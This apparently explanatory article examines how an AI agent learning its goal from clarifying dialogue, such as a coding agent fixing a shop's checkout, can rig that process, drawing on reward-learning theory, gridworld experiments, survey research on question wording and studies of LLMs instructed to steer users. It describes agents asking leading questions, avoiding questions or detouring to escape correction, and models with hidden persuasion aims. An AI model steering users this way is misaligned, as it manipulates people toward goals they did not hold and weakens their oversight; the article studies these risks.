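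Something similar can happen in the checkout example. Suppose the leading dialogue wastes time and cuts the agent's chance of success by five percentage points on both jobs. The agent's average score would be 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.735, still well above the 0.565 it gets after the neutral question. Training on completion would therefore favour the leading dialogue, even though it makes the agent worse at both repairs and retry buttons.

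An agent that maximises its score under an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. If one policy is certain to beat another by every candidate goal, it also beats it by any weighted average of those goals. Both policies lead to the same average goal when the process is unriggable, so the better policy scores higher and the agent picks it. If the process is riggable, the two policies can lead to different average goals, and the agent can end up picking the worse policy because it leads to a goal that gives higher scores.

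The paper's main theorem turns this into an exact test. A learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its candidate goals would make the best-scoring policy sacrifice reward with certainty. To relabel the goals is to replace each reward function with another while leaving alone the way histories select among them. The proof starts from a point where two actions, here called pushing and not pushing, lead to different average goals, and then chooses new rewards like these:

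| | After pushing | After not pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Measured by the average goal that pushing leads to | 1 | 2 |
| Measured by the average goal that not pushing leads to | −1 | 0 |

Pushing loses the agent 1 point under either goal, but the agent still pushes because it then finishes with a score of 1 instead of 0.

The theorem shows that nothing in a riggable process itself prevents this waste, since for some set of rewards with the same structure the best policy would be wasteful. But not every riggable agent wastes effort in this way. Without the penalty, for example, the child who asks the mother loses nothing under either goal.

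### Goals fixed by what would have happened

Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by tying the goal to what would have happened under some fixed behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with three instructions about an envelope.

- Told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can only find out what is there. Its process is uninfluenceable.
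- Told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write its own. Its process is highly riggable.
- Told to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on, it can still write a message and put it in, but the message tells it nothing about what would otherwise have been there. Its process is uninfluenceable again.

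The general construction takes any learning process ρ and a fixed default policy d, and defines the goal for each environment as

P(R | μ, η_d) = Σₕ P(h | d, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

The agent works out which histories would have followed if the default policy had run in environment μ, and applies the original learning process to those histories instead of to what it actually did. For the shop, the default policy could be to ask the neutral question. The goal would then be whatever the owner would have agreed to after that question, so the agent would gain nothing by talking her into a retry button.

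A default policy can also allow for learning. If the default were to read the logs and report their contents, the goal would be whatever the shop owner would have wanted after hearing about the faulty plug-in. Her change of mind would then count as part of the environment, even though she had not yet heard the news.

But the construction works well only if its default is good. If the default were to ask the leading question, the 40 swayed owners would all have the retry button as their goal, and the process would still satisfy the definition. The second part of *Reward function learning* warns that being uninfluenceable doesn't make a process good. A goal that never changes is uninfluenceable, and so is "learn what the adult wants, and do the opposite".

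*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares this counterfactual construction with a more direct one, in which the agent treats what the user wants as an unknown fact and her statements as evidence about it. In the direct version, the designer has to specify how statements relate to wants, and the agent can't correct that model from experience because it never observes the wants themselves. If the model treated every "yes" as equally strong evidence, an agent that happened to ask a leading question would become too confident in the answer. The counterfactual version avoids this problem as long as the agent can learn how people respond and they would respond the same way in the imagined case. Both versions can require a lot of computation.

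Neither version removes an agent's incentive to gather more information. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, such an agent's only incentive to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative. That is usually welcome, but they point out that an agent could also get more informative feedback by forcefully interrogating the user. A milder example would be asking the shop owner thirty careful questions when she has time for two.

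### Three failures in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues turned the career example into a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time, to test whether a simple learning algorithm would find these behaviours. The money square is directly north of the agent's starting point and is worth 10 under the banker goal. The stethoscope is directly south and is worth 1 under the doctor goal. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer settles its goal. If it never asks, its goal stays an even mixture of the two goals. Each turn generally subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward.

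The researchers trained the agent with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much reward each action leads to from each situation, and repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up. They compared this standard agent with a counterfactual agent whose default policy was to go straight to the mother. The counterfactual agent's goal was therefore whatever the mother would say, and the researchers treated that goal as correct when calculating each agent's true reward.

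| What the agent believes the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own reckoning | True reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father, then acts on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
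| The same answer from both, banker or doctor | Asks the father, then acts on his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the standard agent asks the mother even though it already knows her answer, because its learning process makes banking the goal only if her answer is in the history. Walking to her and back takes five turns, while the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money in one. The standard agent also passes over the father, who is nearer, because his answer would leave it with the less rewarding goal. The shop's agent would be doing the same if it knew that the owner would accept a retry button and asked, "Just to confirm, would a retry button be all right?" because her yes would make the easy job official. A supervisor reading the transcript might take this for diligence. In the gridworld, the mother's answer happens to be correct,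 so the detour lowers the agent's reward by only 0.4.

When both parents will say doctor, the agent avoids asking either of them, because asking would commit it to the doctor goal, which offers little reward. As long as it doesn't ask, half of its goal is still banking, so it takes the money and credits itself with a reward of 4.9. By the correct goal, it has achieved nothing and lost 0.1 for the turn. Similarly, a coding agent might be able to tell that the owner would ask for the full repair, avoid asking her, and add a retry button because "fix our checkout failures" could mean either. Since the agent steers the goal by not asking, the transcript contains no leading question.

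The agent avoids the question in this set-up because an unresolved goal still earns half credit for the easy option. If it earned nothing until a parent had answered, avoiding both parents would gain it nothing. But a similar problem can arise in other designs. An article on Arbital, a website of explanations about AI alignment, describes a delivery robot that thinks there is a 60% chance its user wants a package at home and a 40% chance she wants it at the office. The robot heads for her home. One route passes the restaurant where she is having lunch, and if she saw the robot she might correct it. Because a correction would lower its score as measured by its current guess, the robot will take a longer route to avoid her. The article doesn't present this as a serious obstacle. It suggests that the robot could learn that users disapprove of such detours, or that its goal could be defined from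 the start to take account of everything it will later learn.

Having the agent wait until it is sure does not necessarily help either. *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines an AI that faces two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. The AI works out which guard is truthful, and once it is certain, it asks that guard what people want and adopts the answer. This process is riggable because an AI that expects an answer that would be hard to act on can stop just short of certainty and never ask. Similarly, an agent told to start the full repair only once it is certain that the owner wants it could skip the question that would make it certain.

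When either parent might say anything, the agent asks the father because he is nearer. Going to him and then to the goal takes three turns, compared with five for the mother, and the agent treats their answers as equally good. But the mother's answer is the correct one, and the parents disagree half the time. In those cases the agent pursues the wrong career and its true reward is −0.3, which brings its average down to 2.45. *Reward function learning* gives a starker example, in which a robot asks a nearby infant, who answers at random, rather than walk one square further to an adult. Similarly, a shop's agent might ask whichever employee is online and treat the reply as final, when only the owner knows what she wants. This agent saves itself effort in a way that harms the user, but it isn't steering toward easier work, since either answer is equally likely.

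When the parents are certain to agree, asking the father is both quick and correct, and the two agents behave identically.

A reader can check all of these scores by hand, and the standard agent had only 36 situations to learn about. The training runs add evidence that an ordinary learning algorithm will find the manipulative policies without anyone describing them. They don't show how often a language model would do so in conversation with real people.

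### What the theory assumes

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the agent has an accurate causal model of its situation, including probabilities such as how likely each parent is to give each answer. Their theorems concern the best possible policy for such an agent. A language model trained on conversations may predict much less accurately how its questions affect people, and may never reach the best policy. This could make it less manipulative than the theory predicts, though it could still influence users by accident.

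The definitions also rule out influence only over the choice of goal, not over the person. A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent with the fixed goal of making its human teacher smile. Nothing the agent does can change that goal, so its learning process meets the definition of uninfluenceable, yet the agent has an incentive to drug the teacher. An agent trained on user ratings can likewise be described as having the fixed goal "get a high rating", with steering the shop owner as a means to it. To use these definitions to detect the problem, a developer has to treat what the owner wants as the thing the agent is learning, and the rating as a measure of success at it.

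An uninfluenceable process also requires some fact for the agent to learn. Commenters on *Uninfluenceable agents*, an earlier post that set out the definition, disagree about whether such a fact exists. One argues that people construct their ultimate values through reflection, so those values don't exist at the start. Another replies that the values are already implicit in how a person's brain works, since otherwise the person would have no reason to care where the reflection led. The first commenter grants that many narrower wants probably do exist in advance. The shop owner presumably already wants customers to be able to pay, but she may not yet have a view on trading speed for reliability.

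Even where such a fact exists, a designer has to specify what counts as learning it. Armstrong and colleagues note that if the process is "asking a parent", someone must define both "asking" and "parent". For a clarifying agent, someone would have to define a neutral question and agreement. They conclude that any process that humans can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", so the designers of an unriggable one must settle a great deal in advance. But a clarification dialogue is useful because the user can change the goal while the agent is working with her. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify, and *Reward function learning* suggests that people might accept a little rigging in exchange for other benefits, if they could measure and control it.

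## How can a question change the goal it asks about?

In the worked example, the leading question moved 40 of every 100 shop owners from the repair to the retry button. That number was invented, but survey researchers and psychologists have measured effects of this kind for decades. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews research on wording, answer options, question order and people's tendency to agree. A typical experiment gives two versions of a question to random halves of a sample, so a large difference in the answers must come from the question. Most of these experiments concern politics or consumer choices, and a shop owner with a failing checkout has more at stake than someone answering a poll. The experiments give a rough idea of how much each part of a question can matter, but they can't predict how many owners a coding agent would move.

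### The choice of question

When asked to "fix our checkout failures", the agent might first ask, "What should the error message say?" The owner can answer easily, and her answer will help the agent write the message. But the agent hasn't asked whether she wants the cause repaired, and she may not think to bring it up.

An early question can also affect the answers to later ones. In a December 2008 poll described in Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 88% of people who had just answered a question about President Bush's performance said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who hadn't. People who answer multiple-choice questions first are also much more likely to mention ideas from them when they later answer an open-ended question. If the agent asks about the error message and then adds, "Is there anything else you'd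 like me to do?", the owner may well reply with another thought about the message.

These effects can raise or lower agreement. In one poll, 81% of people who had first been asked whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans said that Republican leaders should work with President Obama, compared with 66% of those asked about Republican leaders first. When the order was reversed, 71% said that Democratic leaders should cooperate, compared with 82% of those asked about Democratic leaders first. A designer might therefore struggle to guess which order of questions would lead owners toward the button, but training favours whichever orders score well, without anyone having to guess.

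### The list of options

"Would you like a retry button, a clearer error message, or both?" This question offers the owner three answers, and none of them involves changing the payment code.

After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their vote. Of the voters who heard a list of five issues, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% of those who answered in their own words. The list had a larger effect on the issues it left out. Without the list, 43% of voters named an issue that wasn't on it, but only 8% did after hearing it, even though interviewers accepted other answers.

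*What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports a similar gap. The federal deficit and taxes ranked high when voters considered a list of issues, but only 8% of likely voters named the deficit, and 5% taxes, when asked for their most important issue. This comparison is looser than Pew's because judging listed issues is a different task from naming one. Other experiments have found that issues rank in much the same order whether the question is open or closed, so a list doesn't always distort the answers.

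The way an agent describes an option can also affect whether the user chooses it. In a 2002 poll, 34% of people said it was more important for President Bush to focus on foreign policy than on domestic policy. When the question replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", a part of foreign policy, 52% chose that option. An agent could bias the user's answer to the checkout question by offering "some back-end investigation" alongside "a retry button your customers will see today".

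The order of the options also affects the answer. People tend to favour items near the top of a list they read and near the end of a list they hear. Pew Research Center randomises the order in many of its surveys, which stops the effect from favouring the same answer every time but doesn't remove it.

### Defaults and recommendations

The agent could also make the button the default by saying, "I'll add a retry button unless you'd prefer something else." The owner would then have to object if she wants the repair.

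*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared how often people ended up with an option when they had to decline it and when they had to ask for it. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points in choices between two options. The results varied widely. Forty-six datasets showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and in two the default lowered uptake.

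Defaults worked better when people could read them as advice. Two coders rated from 0 to 2 how much each study's default came across as an endorsement, and each extra point went with an effect about 0.32 standard deviations larger. Defaults also worked better when people saw the preselected option as the status quo. The coders' ratings are a rough measure, since few of the original studies asked participants how they saw the default. Still, they suggest that "I'd recommend the retry button, so I'll add that unless you object" would persuade more owners than the default alone, at least among those who trust the agent. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever set them.

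With the success rates from the checkout example, moving 27 of every 100 owners to the button would raise the agent's average score by 0.27 × 0.55, or about 0.15. That may overstate the gain over a neutral question, because the 27 points are the difference between two opposite defaults. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an organ-donation study in which 82% of participants chose to donate when donation was the default, 42% when the default was not to donate, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Compared with having no default, the first default raised the donation rate by 3 points and the second lowered it by 37. In the checkout example, shifts of those sizes toward the button would raise the agent's average score by about 0.02 and 0.20. The agent's gain from a default therefore depends heavily on what owners would have chosen without one. *The Limits of Defaults* also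 notes that recent studies have found smaller and less consistent effects than the early ones.

### Costs and difficulty

The agent might say, "I can look for the cause, but it could take weeks and might disrupt other parts of the site." All of this may be true, but it can still tilt the owner's choice if the agent doesn't also say that the button would leave payments failing.

In January 2003, Pew Research Center found that 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties", support fell to 43%. The longer question may have produced more considered answers, since some people might otherwise have overlooked the real possibility of casualties. An agent that mentions a real downside may help in the same way, but it risks steering the user if it mentions the downsides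 of only one option. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to avoid this by giving a benefit and a downside for each option in a clarifying question.

An agent can also give the same odds in different words, such as telling the owner that the repair works four times in ten or that it fails six times in ten. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that found an average framing effect of 0.31 standard deviations on risky choices, less than half the average effect of a default.

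### Presuppositions and restatements

An agent that asks "Where should the retry button go?" assumes that there will be one. An owner who wants the underlying fault repaired instead has to reject that assumption as well as say what they want.

The closest survey evidence is mixed and concerns questions that present only one side. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, quote an older review that concluded people choose an option more often when a question presents it alone than when it also presents an alternative. But they also cite two works that found little or no difference. In their own twelve experiments, most with about 200 people, readers gave texts the same ratings whether they judged a positive statement, such as "this story is interesting", or used a scale from "uninteresting" to "interesting".

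The evidence is stronger that some people agree with whatever a question proposes. According to Pew Research Center, less informed respondents are more likely to agree with a statement put to them, and the tendency grows when an interviewer is present. A shopkeeper who doesn't know how her payment software works is in a similar position when an agent asks her to confirm a technical plan.

The agent can also change a goal while appearing to repeat it. Suppose the owner says, "I'd like payments to work, but customers should at least know when one has failed." The agent replies, "So you want customers to know when a payment fails. I'll add a message and a retry button. Is that right?" The agent has left out her goal of working payments and kept only the least she would accept.

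Small changes in wording can change people's answers even when the content stays almost the same. In a 2005 poll by Pew Research Center, 51% of people supported a law letting doctors give dying patients "the means to end their lives", but only 44% did when the question described this as helping patients commit suicide. Kamoen and colleagues describe the best-known case, a 1941 experiment that asked one group whether the government should forbid speeches against democracy and another whether it should allow them. There was a 21% gap between the share of people who said no to forbidding the speeches and the share who said yes to allowing them, although the two answers seem to mean the same thing. A later meta-analysis found that this gap is large on average but varies greatly between studies, and in some it reverses.

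An agent could steer an owner toward a quick fix by asking, "Should I rule out a quick fix?" An owner who would never have asked for one may still say no, because she sees no reason to forbid it. If the agent then restates her answer as "you're happy with a quick fix", it treats her lack of objection as a goal.

### The number of questions

An agent might tell the owner, "Before I look for the cause, I have twelve questions about your payment set-up. Or I can add a retry button now." The questions make finding the cause more work for the owner than adding the button.

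There is little evidence that long questioning changes what people settle for. Wang and Ai (2021), in *Controlling the Risk of Conversational Search via Reinforcement Learning*, warn that over-specific questions can overwhelm users and that poor ones can drive them away. They train a search system to decide whether to answer or ask again, using real conversations from a Microsoft support forum to simulate the user. In training, an irrelevant question brings a penalty and ends the conversation. The experiments therefore assume that users are impatient and don't test whether they are. Even if real users are this impatient, they may leave instead of accepting the easier goal, in which case the agent gains nothing by wearing them down.

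### Changed answers and changed preferences

A question may change what a person says without changing what she wants. Research on the forbid/allow gap suggests that the two wordings change what "yes" and "no" mean, not which attitudes come to mind, so people with the same attitude answer differently. An owner whose answer changes in this way still wants the cause repaired, but the agent has recorded a different goal.

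In other cases, the user may have no preference before the question is asked. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. One bet gave a good chance of a small prize, and the other a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic later argued from findings like this that people often construct a preference while answering, using whatever the question makes prominent, instead of recalling one they already had.

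The retry button is like the safer bet, and the repair is like the riskier one. If the pattern carries over, the owner would choose the button when asked "Which would you rather have?" but put a higher value on the repair when asked "How much would each be worth to your business?" Neither question sounds leading, but an agent trained on completed tasks could still learn to prefer asking the first. It would be hard to say which answer was the owner's real preference.

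People still have some goals before anyone asks about them. The shop owner wants customers to be able to pay, and the wording of a question is unlikely to change that. Her preferences are more likely to form during the dialogue when she faces a trade-off she hasn't considered, and clarifying questions are often about such trade-offs.

### Control of the menu

An agent can get its way without any of these psychological effects if it controls which proposals the user can accept. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses this power in local referendums on public spending. An official, called the agenda setter, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fall-back level that the law has fixed in advance. Voters know what they want and vote for whichever of the two levels they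 prefer.

The same reasoning applies to the scope of a job. Suppose the shop owner's ideal scope is 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 means no work and 10 means rebuilding the whole checkout. The further a result is from 8, the less she likes it:

value of scope x = −|x − 8|

She accepts an offer if it is at least as close to 8 as what she would have after refusing. The agent aims for the smallest scope it can get, but it scores only if she accepts an offer.

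| If the owner refuses | Offers she would accept | What she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| She has nothing (0) | Anything on the scale | The smallest job that counts, perhaps 1 |
| She can reach 5 without the agent | 5 to 10 | 5 |
| She can write in her own answer, and the agent must follow it | Her own choice | 8 |

In the first case, a job of size 1 is far from what she wants, but it is better than nothing, so she says yes. In the second, the agent has to match what she could do alone, and she ends up no better off than if she had never asked the agent. This can happen even if she has no false beliefs, and each "yes" is sensible given the choice she faces.

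In Romer and Rosenthal's own model, the agenda setter has the opposite aim, and is someone like a school superintendent who wants the largest budget that will pass. With no upper limit on the scale, voters whose ideal is 8 would approve a budget of up to 11 if rejecting it left them with 5, and up to 16 if rejecting it left them with nothing. In both versions, a worse fallback gives the proposer more power.

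In Oregon before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected a proposed budget often had to fall back on very little money or none. From 1987 to 1990, it could fall back on at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the prospect of little or no money.

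The model leaves out much of what happens in a conversation. Romer and Rosenthal assume a single vote and a setter who knows every voter's preferences. An agent has to guess where the owner's limit lies, and if it offers too little, she may argue or go elsewhere. But her decision depends on what she believes her fallback is. If the agent tells her that nobody else could untangle her payment code, she may accept an offer of 1 even though she could have reached 5 with a freelancer's help.

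The third case also assumes that she knows she wants 8 and will bother to type it. The voters who heard five issues could have named another, but few did. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* reports that people skip open questions more often than closed ones, partly because picking from a list is quicker. A box for the owner's own answer therefore weakens the agent's control of the menu but probably doesn't eliminate it.

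### How current products ask

Developers' documentation describes several formats for clarifying questions. The table covers Anthropic's tool for its Claude models, the tool described in *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION* from LangChain (a widely used framework for building agents), a toolkit from Cognipeer (a small vendor), and NVIDIA's clarifier for research tasks.

| Developer | Form of the question | Can the user type her own answer? |
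|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One to four multiple-choice questions at a time, with two to four options each | Yes, if the application adds an "Other" choice |
| LangChain | Free text, one choice from a list, or several choices | Yes, always |
| Cognipeer | Free text or a list of options | Yes, unless the application's developer turns this off |
| NVIDIA | A question in plain text, for up to three turns by default | Yes, always |

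In Anthropic's tool, the application displays the model's questions and options and returns the answers. It can also let the user dismiss the questions and type a general reply.

A model that writes its own options can recommend one by writing "recommended" in the option's text, even if the format has no separate field for recommendations. NVIDIA's clarifier returns only a decision on whether to ask a question and the question's text, so any recommendation would have to appear in that text.

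A plain-text question can still give the user a list of answers to choose from. In NVIDIA's example, a user wants research on renewable energy, and the agent asks whether she is interested in economic impacts "from a GDP perspective, job creation, or both". She answers "both". If the agent had asked an open question, she might have mentioned household energy bills, or she might have struggled to think of anything.

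These formats have ordinary uses and aren't evidence of steering. A short list reduces typing and can show a user options she didn't know existed, as with the novice hiker who had never heard of lug depth. A recommendation can pass on expertise, and limiting the number of questions saves the user time. An agent could use the same multiple-choice card to let the shop owner choose between repairing the cause and adding a retry button, or between two colours for the button.

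## How do people respond to leading advice and to clarifying questions?

Unlike a fixed survey question, an assistant can respond to objections and adapt its case to the user, so it might move people further than a default or a choice of words does. Several recent experiments have tested this by having people talk to a language model before they choose. In most of them, the researchers told the model which option to promote. Those experiments measure how much a model can influence people, but not whether training a model on a score would lead it to use that influence.

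### Assistants told to steer

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 233 people. Each participant worked through three scenarios, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, or about emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had a pre-written request from an imaginary user and four options, one of which suited the request best. In the purchase scenarios, the other three were a product with signs of an online scam, one that exceeded the user's budget and needs, and one that looked cheap but tied the user to a subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

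All the assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had a profile of the participant's personality. The researchers told the neutral assistant to give unbiased help. They gave the second a hidden aim of earning points, with 100 for persuading the participant to choose one particular worse option, 50 for either of the other two worse options, and none for the best. The third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

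| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: shifted to a worse option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: shifted toward the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: called the assistant helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional: shifted to a worse option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: shifted toward the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
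| Emotional: called the assistant helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim. On either set of figures, the assistant with a hidden aim moved about 26 to 33 more people in every hundred to a worse option than the neutral one did. The neutral assistant's rate is high partly because the researchers also counted people who switched from one bad option to another. They also suspect that GPT-4o has its own biases.

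The tactics didn't increase the shift, but they may have made the influence easier to notice. Among people who discussed purchases, 28.9% of those whose assistant had both the hidden aim and the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim and none of those with the neutral assistant.

Sabour and colleagues describe the helpfulness figures as comparable across the three assistants. That fits the emotional scenarios for the assistant with only a hidden aim, which scored within one point of the neutral assistant. It fits the purchase scenarios less well, where the assistant with tactics scored almost 19 points below the neutral one. The six groups averaged only about 39 people, so a few participants could change these gaps noticeably. Still, more than three-quarters of the people in every group called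 the assistant helpful.

The journal PNAS published a later version of the paper in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a blog post about that version, the hidden aim raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five to eight times. The largest shifts were 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional difficulties. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users*, a news report, described this as people choosing badly "five to eight times more often", which is a much bigger effect. If 28% of people would choose badly without the hidden aim, multiplying the odds by five raises the share to about 66%, a little over twice as many.

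The points resemble a completion score that is higher for some goals than for others, but the researchers put them in the model's instructions and didn't train the model on them. The participants also judged options for an imaginary user and bought nothing. They had no latent goal of their own at stake, which may have made them easier to steer than a shop owner who is losing orders.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants believed they could keep the book they picked. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading language models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as "sponsored", so sponsorship was unrelated to quality.

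On the search page, which listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one. In a chat that also listed them first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not a reliable difference. When the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored books, the share rose to 61.2%. All five models were about equally persuasive.

Only 22.3% of people who talked to the persuading model reported any bias. When the researchers also told the model to hide its intent, only 14.6% reported bias, and 40.7% still chose a sponsored book. When people saw a warning and a visible "Sponsored" label, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, a share not reliably lower than without the warning and label.

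The models rarely invented facts. They described sponsored books at length and glowingly, while giving the others short, flat descriptions or adding caveats. Salvi and colleagues found that people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model cast doubt on the alternatives or undersold them. The researchers didn't vary these behaviors at random, so the link may not be causal, but it fits the earlier survey result about mentioning the costs of only one option.

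Influence of this size can also help people. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, while one promoting the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers, who were paid for their influence, also moved people toward the fund they promoted, but less than the chatbot did.

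Expertise may not protect people much from leading advice when several answers are defensible. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, to analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. For each of four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and participants didn't know about the coin flip.

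On the analytical decisions, the experts went with the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's assigned side on the final recommendation had a much less clear effect, about 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But in a later, exploratory analysis, the agent's sides on the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A coding agent could similarly influence the outcome without arguing about it directly, through a run of small questions like those about the retry button, where each answer narrows the task a little further.

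The largest of these experiments, reported in Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), had 10,101 participants and also used a model that researchers had told to steer people.

### When advice moves people less

Advice from a model doesn't always push people in a harmful direction. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made choices across 30 kinds of decision. The model flattered them and gave them more reasons for the option they already leaned toward than for the alternative. On average, this moved people away from the option they leaned toward, although most of the experts the researchers surveyed had expected the opposite. Making the model more flattering weakened this effect but didn't cancel the influence of the information it gave.

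If information accounts for most of the effect of advice, an agent's selection of facts may influence users more than its flattery. A shop owner who leans toward the full repair might give it up because of the news about her plug-in, or because she heard only about the repair's risks. We can't tell from the average in Schwardmann's experiment which kind of change a particular user made.

Sometimes advice has no measurable effect on what people do. In Cheung (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants made a donation decision with real money. Some first discussed it with a chatbot, some with another person, and some with nobody. Participants judged the chatbot more convincing and trustworthy than the human adviser, but donations didn't differ between the three groups. People may have firmer views about giving to charity than about which fitness tracker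 a fictional person should buy. Advisers may also have argued in different directions, so that their effects cancelled out in the average.

Salvi and colleagues found influence that most people hadn't noticed, while Cheung found that advisers impressed people without changing their decisions. How persuasive an assistant seems to users is therefore a poor guide to how much it influences them.

### Checking less after a clarifying question

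All these experiments studied how a model's advice might change a person's mind. In a clarification dialogue, the agent also asks the user for information, which may affect how carefully she examines the result. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who each made three everyday decisions with an assistant's help. Half received an answer immediately after sending a request, while the other half first answered two clarifying questions.

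Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a preference that the request left open. In one scenario, a user buying a smart lock needed it installed within a week but could install it herself or have someone else do it. When the assistant asked questions, it asked about the open preferences in two of the three parts, and its answer followed the participant's choices there. In the third part, and in all three parts for participants who received no questions, the answer followed one of the two possible preferences, chosen at random.

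The researchers assembled the answers from paragraphs they had prepared and checked. Each participant received one answer that met every requirement and two that each broke one requirement. For example, an answer might respect the user's wish to fit the lock herself but recommend a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. For participants who had answered questions, one fault was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other was in the part it hadn't. Participants could catch either fault by comparing the answer with the list of requirements beside the chat.

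People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing an answer, compared with 81 seconds for those who hadn't. They were also faster when the answer had no faults, so the other group wasn't slower only because it stopped to examine faults. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of all answers unchanged, compared with 46% for those who hadn't.

That increase occurred partly because the tailored answers suited people better. Participants requested changes based on personal preference for 11% of answers, compared with 19% without questions. But acceptance rose about as much for faulty answers, from 39% to 52%, as for faultless ones, from 61% to 76%. After answering questions, people were more willing to accept an answer but not noticeably better at telling a good one from a faulty one. The differences in acceptance were only narrowly statistically significant, so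 a larger repeat of the experiment would be useful.

The table covers only the faulty answers and separates them by where the fault was.

| | No questions | Fault in a part the assistant asked about | Fault in the other part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole answer unchanged | 39% | 60% | 43% |
| Kept the faulty paragraph | 57% | 72% | 59% |
| Named the fault when requesting changes | 38% | 23% | 37% |
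| Said afterwards that they had noticed it | 50% | 37% | 43% |

People were more likely to miss or tolerate a fault when the assistant had asked about that part of the decision. When the fault was in the part it hadn't asked about, they treated it much as they would have if the assistant had asked nothing. The differences between the two kinds of fault are reliable in the first three rows but not in the last. Overall, people who answered questions were not reliably worse at naming faults (30% against 38%) or noticing them (40% against 50%).

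People can also notice a fault without acting on it. After the experiment, the researchers explained each fault and asked participants whether they had spotted it. Participants had kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they said they had spotted the fault. Some may have decided the fault didn't matter, and others may have claimed in hindsight to have seen it.

The questions in this experiment were balanced, and the assistant had no reason to prefer either answer. The experiment is therefore evidence that clarification can reduce checking, but it is not evidence that the questions steered anyone's goal.

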